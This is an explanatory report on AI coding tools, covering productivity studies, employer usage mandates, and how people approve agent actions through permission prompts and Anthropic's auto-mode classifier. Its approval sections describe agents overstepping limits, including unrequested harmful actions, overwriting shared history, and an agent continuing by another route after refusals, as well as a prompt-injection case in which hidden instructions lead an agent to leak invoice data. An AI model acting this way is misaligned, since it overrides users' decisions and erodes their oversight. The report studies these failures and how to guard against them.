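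These answers can both be right. Imagine that our programmer has an agent build a page of charts showing how often people reset their passwords. It takes her half a day and would have taken a week without AI. She did that task about ten times as fast, but without AI she would never have built the page, and nobody needed it much. Once a kind of work becomes cheap, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. Averaging the speed-up over everything they now do will then overstate how much more they achieve. (There are exceptions, because AI can also make valuable work possible that nobody could have attempted.)

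Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from random. Still, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and it's hard to believe that nothing changed in between.

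To avoid asking people for estimates, Epoch AI, a research organisation, used three language models to assess the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. The models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours by this estimate. The share was around 1% for the rest of that year, then rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second.

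So on a growing number of days, the engineers produced more code than anyone could have written by hand. But the three models gave very different estimates of the hours, with the highest two and a half times the lowest on a typical pull request. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved because without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else, which is also why speed overstates value.

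### More code, somewhat more software

The consultancy Bain estimates that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The rest includes finding out what people need, reviewing, debugging and meetings.

Suppose coding takes 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, and AI makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes 1.2 hours and everything else still takes 28, for a total of 29.2 hours, so the whole job is 40/29.2, or 1.37, times faster. If the coding took no time, that figure would only rise to 1.43. If the coding took 1.2 hours but reviewing the AI's code added five, the figure would fall from 1.37 to 1.17.

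Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. They followed the code from the lines a developer writes, through commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests, to releases, the versions that a project makes available to its users. With autocompletion and both kinds of agent, those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone, output rose at each stage as follows:

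| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The tools did become more useful. Autocompletion alone raised commits by about 40%, and adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

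This wasn't a randomised trial, and people may start using a new tool just as they get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features. Their activity also jumped, but the effect disappeared within weeks. After people adopted Docker, a non-AI programming tool, commits settled about 23% higher. The increase after people adopted agents was several times as large and lasted for at least 30 weeks.

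The 180% rise in commits is an average of each developer's own percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two affects it as much as one who goes from ten to twenty. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The figure for releases comes from a much smaller group, because it leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI and so had no baseline. Some of the gap between the two figures could therefore reflect differences between the two groups of developers.

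Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as review. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly the stage initially responds to extra input, and *σ* is how easily extra input can replace human work. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, a low value that makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, twice as much code gives 21% more output at the next stage. Ten times as much code gives 26% more, and so does an unlimited amount, because the extra code has to wait for someone to deal with it.

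In practice, people can spend the hours they save on coding on review, so more work would get through. In the model, an agent's work also has no value until a person has reviewed it, unless the agent needs no review at all. Anyone who merges code without reading it avoids the limit set by review, but may let in more bugs or understand the code less.

More releases don't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading free software. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The data can't yet show whether the new applications are worse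 or people need longer to find them. The data also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of what programmers do.

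## What part did employers' mandates and usage targets play?

In 2025 some employers began requiring their programmers to use AI, before anyone had good evidence that it saved experienced programmers time. They later set usage targets. By late 2026 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had dropped or softened theirs, after staff inflated the numbers and the bills grew. The mandates probably hastened a change that was coming anyway. They got reluctant people to try the tools, but distorted the figures managers used to judge whether the tools helped.

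### From an expectation to a quota

The best-known mandate is a memo that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, sent to his staff in March 2025 and made public in April because somebody was leaking it. Lütke set no numerical target for AI use. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), he called using AI well "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" and said performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show that AI couldn't do the work (Nolan, 2025).

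Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was stricter. His company had bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and when he heard that it might take several quarters to get every engineer started, he gave them until the end of the week. He said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had held a Saturday meeting with the engineers who missed the deadline and fired those who had no good reason (Fortune, 2025). He had required them only to start using the tools, with no minimum amount of use. Coinbase also wanted AI to write 50% of its new code by the end of September, up from 33%, according to Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools*.

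Other employers built AI use into pay and promotion. Meta told staff in November 2025 that it would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Microsoft made AI use mandatory for developers and a core measure in their appraisals, and the consultancy Accenture tied senior promotions to it, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). An internet company in Shenzhen required its programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI or have the shortfall count against them in their quarterly review, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026).

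### What the numbers count

The oldest of these measures is the acceptance rate, the share of an AI tool's suggestions that programmers accept. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reported that the rate for one company's in-house tool rose from 4.7% to 38% in six months, and treated this as a sign of quality. It may have been, but a tool's makers can also raise the rate by showing only short, obvious suggestions, and programmers can raise it by accepting everything and deleting what they don't want. Accepted suggestions also don't guarantee faster work, as METR's first trial showed.

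The share of code written by AI depends on how much code the AI uses to do a job. If a programmer writes 50 lines by hand and an agent writes another 50, the AI share is 50%. If the agent uses 200 lines to do the same work, the share rises to 80%, but the software is no better. The share also depends on which code is counted as written by AI. Programmers at one company in Shenzhen kept posting screenshots in a chat group to complain that its system had classed their AI code as handwritten.

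Google and Anthropic have published the most quoted figures on how much of their code AI writes. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. It later put the share at 50%, then 75%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

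Google and Anthropic must be counting different things, so these figures don't show that Anthropic is slightly ahead. Around the start of 2025 Google's figure was over 25% and Anthropic's was a few percent, and it's hard to believe that Google's engineers were using AI ten times as much as the people who make Claude. Google's early figure comes from a time when AI mostly completed lines as people typed, whereas Anthropic's rose sharply with the release of Claude Code. Google's series probably mixes the two kinds of use, with accepted suggestions at the start and whole changes by agents at the end. Both companies sell coding tools, and neither figure measures the share of the *work* that AI does, since writing code is only part of the job.

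Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are the easiest measure to inflate. In April 2026 news emerged of "Claudeonomics", a ranking that a Meta employee had built from company data on more than 85,000 colleagues. It gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some people left agents running for hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Long runs raise the count especially fast because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step.

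Merged pull requests are closer to finished work, but a programmer can split one change across several. She could submit her password-reset page, which touches six files, as one pull request or six.

A target for pull requests need not lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most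 a fifth of the gain.

These checks make crude gaming unlikely. They're weaker evidence that the company got twice as much done, because agents may use more lines for the same job, and He and colleagues say that none of the checks measures the value of the added code. The target also didn't account for reviewers' workload or AI spending. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer grew only 1.7-fold, so each pull request cost about twelve times as much in AI fees.

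### Did the mandates cause the adoption?

Many programmers adopted AI without being told to. Some refused to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some developers were using Cursor months before the mandate.

Offering people a tool doesn't mean they'll use it, as Microsoft found when few developers in its Copilot trial signed up at first.

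The clearest jump in AI use after a mandate comes from outside software. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. In the first month, 14.8% tried it. The company then demanded 200 queries a month from everyone, with a warning for the first failure and a 200-yuan fine for repeated ones. Another 31.2% tried the assistant in April and 9.1% in May. The company imposed the rule on everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, but it's hard to see what else would have tripled the share of staff who had tried the assistant by the end of April.

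At the software company, output hardly changed when the mandate came in. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, whenever that was, and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues think the mandate caused the main wave of adoption. That may be right, but the company introduced Claude Code at about the same time, and a good new tool might have caused it by itself.

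Colleagues seem to strongly influence whether an engineer tries a coding agent. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, after the company gave them access to Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal. They grouped engineers who reported to the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of an engineer's group had used the agent in the previous two weeks, her odds of trying it that week were about three times those of an engineer whose group had not used it at all. If her direct manager used it, her odds were 82% higher. People in the same group do similar work, so some may have started together because the agent suited that work. Microsoft also required developers to use AI, so the study can't show how fast the agent would have spread without that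 requirement.

Mandates look most useful for getting people to try a tool for the first time. They explain much less about who keeps using it or who benefits.

### The case for targets and the case against

Managers who set targets argue that people rarely change their habits without a push. Lütke wrote that many give up after one prompt because the answer disappoints them. Learning also costs time at the start and pays off later. At the software company, developers' output was 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI and twice that level after nine, so a manager who judged the tools after one quarter would have seen about half of the eventual gain. (The models improved during those months too, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.)

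Some managers defend even the token rankings. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, admitted that the measure was imperfect but valued it as a way to turn adoption into a game. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, considered it acceptable that staff could manipulate the count and that some of the use was worthless. One of her employees used more than $50,000 worth of tokens in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026).

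Critics reply that targets reward volume. A programmer who spends an hour reading an agent's diff adds nothing to her token count or her merged pull requests, and if she replaces a bad part with her own code, her share of AI-written code goes down. All three measures therefore favour the person who accepts the change without reading it. Demands for more output can also hinder learning. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a "productivity pressure paradox" in which developers have to slow down for a while to learn a new tool, but under time pressure they go back to what they already know. One systems engineer told The Irish Times that the campaign at his workplace had led to AI errors that took a long time to repair.

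The medical-device company provides the best evidence of the effects of a usage target. Among those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged near the end of the month, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

In July 2025 the company cut the target to 100 because staff found 200 too burdensome. Some branches told their employees at once, while 15 kept enforcing the old target until at least December, so Gong and colleagues could compare the two groups. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person a month, about 90% of them repeats or off-task, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

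Sales staff under the lower target also sold 7% more. I would expect a smaller effect if the only benefit was saved time.

Even at two minutes each, the 26 or so wasted queries take less than an hour a month. Perhaps the quota also distracted people or reduced their goodwill, or perhaps the 7% is an overestimate. Either way, the extra AI use the higher target produced was close to worthless.

### Employers change the targets

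Meta's ranking disappeared within days of the news reports. The company said this was because people had shared its data outside the company, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. In May 2026 Amazon closed KiroRank, a ranking of token use that it said employees had built informally. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff. Some employees had been using an internal agent called MeshClaw to raise their token counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*.

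Performance reviews changed next. In September 2026, Meta told engineers that it would not measure their impact by token counts or adoption dashboards, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. Meta maintains that it had always judged people on their contributions.

In October Amazon published guidance for its engineers that called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" when managers consider them apart from results. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, the guidance calls that "a finding, not a failing". But Amazon still lets managers look at usage figures alongside other evidence and expects AI to be central to software engineering.

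Cost was a major reason for these changes. AI providers were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, so employers now paid for any tokens staff used to pad their counts. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month for each coding tool, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. Microsoft gave each division a token budget in July. Most recently, Salesforce set monthly limits of $100 to $1,000 depending on a person's job, as Kervin's *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (2026) reported on 1 December. But in November some employers were still requiring staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

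Profits gave managers little reason to keep paying for heavy AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies that saw any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey covers AI in every part of a business, so it doesn't isolate software development. The effect may also have grown at companies that already saw one.

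## How much does a person approve at one time?

A programmer using Copilot in 2021 approved a line or a function at a time. By 2026 she could approve a finished pull request or a whole application at once. She could also approve the agent's individual steps, such as running a command, but in August 2026 Anthropic began handing most of those decisions to a second model by default. Anthropic had good evidence that people who click through prompts miss most of the dangerous commands, but it did not compare the model with people who read each prompt carefully.

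### From a line to a whole application

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy by what a coding tool may do without permission and what a person must still approve. L0 is autocompletion. At L5, an agent starts maintenance work by itself, and people approve only the policies that govern it and any exceptions. The table lists levels L0 to L4 beside what a programmer approves. A plan has no level of its own because an agent can write one before almost any kind of work.

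| What she approves | What she sees | What she can undo | What can go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A suggested line (L0) | The line, where she is typing | All of it, with a keystroke | Its effect on code elsewhere |
| A function from a chat (L1) | The function and an explanation | All of it, until she runs it | Whether it fits the rest of the program |
| A diff across several files (L2) | Every line added or removed | All of it, through version control | Unchanged code that the edit breaks |
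| A command (L3) | The text of the command | Changes to saved files, but not data already sent elsewhere | What a script does once it starts |
| A plan | The intended steps, in English | All of it, since no work has begun | Details the plan leaves out |
| A pull request (L4) | A summary, a diff and test results | The change to the code | What the agent did along the way |
| A deployed application (L4) | The application running | The code, but not leaked or lost data | Most of the code, and any feature she didn't try |

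The reset link's 24-hour expiry is easy to miss in a long diff. It is even harder to notice if she approves the page by trying it on the finished site, because she would have to go back to an old link hours later.

The levels describe how a developer uses a tool, so the same agent can work at L2 when she checks each diff and at L4 when she leaves it running overnight. Jha and colleagues single out L3 and L4 as the levels where the risks change. At L3 and above, the agent runs commands, so its mistakes can damage her machine even if she rejects all its code. At L4 and above, she approves only the result, and by then a mistake may have reached systems she shares with other people.

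Running commands also created a second kind of approval. She can reject code after the agent writes it, but a command takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the diff. An agent working on the reset page could upload the site's customer list and still return 200 lines of good code.

### Permission prompts and how people avoid them

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects its next action. Claude Code originally showed these prompts by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

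An approval prompt shows the command but may reveal little about what the command will do. Anyone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever instructions that file contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80, the actions went ahead automatically.

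A user can read a clear approval prompt and still miss a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks her whether it may send `report.csv` to the auditor. She has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

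People who tire of prompts can write an allow-list, which is a set of standing rules such as "always allow the test command". By June 2026, 49.5% of those using Claude Code in the terminal had written such a rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rule for one harmless command is fairly safe, but many people had allowed every command that starts with `python`. That rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules about as broad as the Python one. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had effectively stopped controlling what the agent could run.

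Bypass mode, set in Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, turns off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. A sandbox is a safer way to avoid prompts, but someone has to configure it for each new tool, and many tasks need the network access that a strict sandbox blocks.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts. It handles each action as follows:

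1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.
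4. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first one flagged.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

In an early test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The company also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user might have asked an agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

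Anthropic was frank about the 17%. For people who carefully approve every action, it wrote, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The second step in the list matters just as much for the quality of the software. An edit that sets the reset link to last 24 hours is an ordinary change inside the project, so it never reaches the classifier. Auto mode is meant to stop the agent from doing damage, and someone else has to check that the page works as it should.

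### Experienced users

Many people had stopped approving each step well before Anthropic changed the default. In the company's usage study of early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

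Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong, while beginners who approve every action can stop it by refusing a prompt and so rarely need to interrupt. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean experienced users catch as many mistakes. They left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, and they couldn't interrupt when they weren't watching. People also interrupt for other reasons. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who mistrusted the agent may also have quit well before their 750th session, which would raise the later figure for automatic approval even if nobody changed their habits.

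Data from Anthropic's public API suggest that people supervise less as tasks get harder. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches.

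### Anthropic's case for changing the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans ran in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. In its evidence for the change, published a week earlier, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

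The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If nearly all commands are safe, a careful reader will approve nearly all of them, and the classifier let through 99.6% of harmless actions in the earlier test. The figure for plans is more informative because it comes from people using the same product. They do say no when they get a readable description of what the agent will do and changing it takes no work. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

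To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the prompt for one ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous command instead. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures, with two of the four cells worked out by subtraction, give this breakdown:

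| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. Adding a person who approves commands out of habit would therefore have helped very little.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so some of the drop could reflect differences between testers with short sessions and those with long ones. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers were already missing about 83% near the start.

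### Habitual clicking and careful reading

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and announced the result together with a change to its product. The company has a commercial interest in long uninterrupted runs, which the announcement promotes. The counts may still be right, but outside researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

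The setting may have lowered the testers' score. They were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and no colleagues to answer to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may have thought they were in such an environment, where approving a risky command can be sensible.

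People have done much better in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, and those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

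Neither result contradicts Anthropic's, because problems were far more common in both experiments than in Anthropic's study, and people probably look harder when they keep finding them. Half of the requests in the first experiment were unsafe, and seven of the 18 actions in the second went too far. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session that might include dozens of prompts. This is closer to ordinary work, where dangerous commands are rarer still.

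The planted commands may also have made the classifier look better than it is in everyday use, because they were clearly dangerous. It missed 11% of them, compared with 17% in the earlier test, which used real sessions in which the agent was trying to help and went too far, though Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the improvements.

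Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and an action counted as seriously harmful if the model rated it at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These were people's own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users had chosen their own mode, and perhaps those who chose manual approval were doing riskier work. Also, if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful ones would be lower there even if auto mode prevented nothing.

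The announcement reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded even with the approval prompts bypassed and no extra safeguards, so the result is due almost entirely to the models themselves and has little to do with approval.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these objections are unlikely to reverse it for people who click through prompts. Anthropic has no measurement for people who read every prompt, and no group of testers was told to look for dangerous commands. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

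### How developers say they decide

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 practitioners the researchers interviewed said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

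Half of developers say they read their prompts carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in seven, fewer than that would suggest. People may read more closely on their own projects, or they may overestimate their own care, and a survey can't settle which. Three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People therefore think some prompts deserve more attention than others, though many tools present them all in much the same way.

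For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, from running privileged commands to reading secrets such as passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's *code*. Developers were most likely to let the agent reach the internet or outside services this way, with 36% often doing so, and least likely to let it read secrets, at 21%.

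The researchers acknowledge that a developer who approves familiar, low-risk requests without close review isn't necessarily making a mistake. More worryingly, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually.

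Developers' reasons for stepping in may help explain why they rejected so many plans in Anthropic's data. In this survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch more for mistakes about what to build than for dangerous commands, and a plan lets them check for those mistakes by reading a few sentences.

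### Matching approval to risk

Hossain and colleagues showed some of their volunteers an approval screen that repeated the user's original instruction and stated the consequence of the action, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the ordinary prompt to 24.2% with this screen. Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance.

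Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the new screen and 16 with the ordinary one. For a developer who gets 100 prompts a day, that adds up to 55 minutes instead of 27. She would have time for the better prompt only if the tool asked her much less often.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking less often might also be safer, because routine requests use up attention that a person needs for the dangerous one. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and could come at any point, and the user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If the tool asks about every action, her chance of catching the dangerous one is 11%. If a filter that recognises 89% of dangerous actions sends her only ten prompts, her chance is 0.89 × 17%, or about 15%. If the filter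 blocked the actions it flags instead of asking her, the chance of stopping the dangerous one would be 89%.

Yan tested whether people could reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% for people who decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since one of the actions was a harmless phone call to confirm a flight. The groups also weren't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people protect themselves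 better when they write their own rules.

Wu and colleagues propose that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some remain forbidden. Somebody has to decide which are which, and when reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately about the risk. (Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.)

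A tool could instead learn from each developer. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores every proposed action on features such as the size of the change, its sensitivity and how often the developer has refused similar ones. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead and leaves a note for later, or waits for the developer's approval. In a test with an invented cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model rated as worth asking about, plus two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. The test covered only 11 operations and involved no real developers.

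Salerno and colleagues point out that learning from approvals has a drawback, because a developer may approve repeatedly out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. A tool that treats those approvals as her preference will ask for her approval even less often.

Refusals are also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. The researchers suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

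They also want prompts to show whether and how an action can be undone. Wu and colleagues want tools to make more mistakes reversible, so that less depends on catching each one in advance. They recommend checkpoints that cover an agent's other actions as well as its code. But someone has to notice a mistake before reversing it, and only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

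## What happens when people ship code they have not read?

Unread code usually works as far as its owner can see, but it seems to contain more security flaws than code that people wrote or helped to write. Researchers have mostly measured who wrote the code, though, not whether anyone read it. The flaws may not matter in a private tool whose mistakes hurt only its maker. The best-documented accidents involved software that strangers could access or that held live data.

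### What counts as vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post in early February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading the diff and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

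Within weeks people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. Willison (2025) objected to this in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He defines vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code. If a person has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, he calls that software development.

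The looser meaning has spread anyway. Jha and colleagues use the term for any development that relies mainly on natural language, however much people check the code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviewed 266 sources and left code review out of its basic definition because the sources disagree about it. Two large studies described below classify software by how much of the code AI wrote, so both count a programmer who carefully reads every line her agent writes, but changes none, as a vibe coder.

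### Who ships unread code

Some people who don't read the code couldn't understand it if they did. Lovable, which builds web applications from a description, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*).

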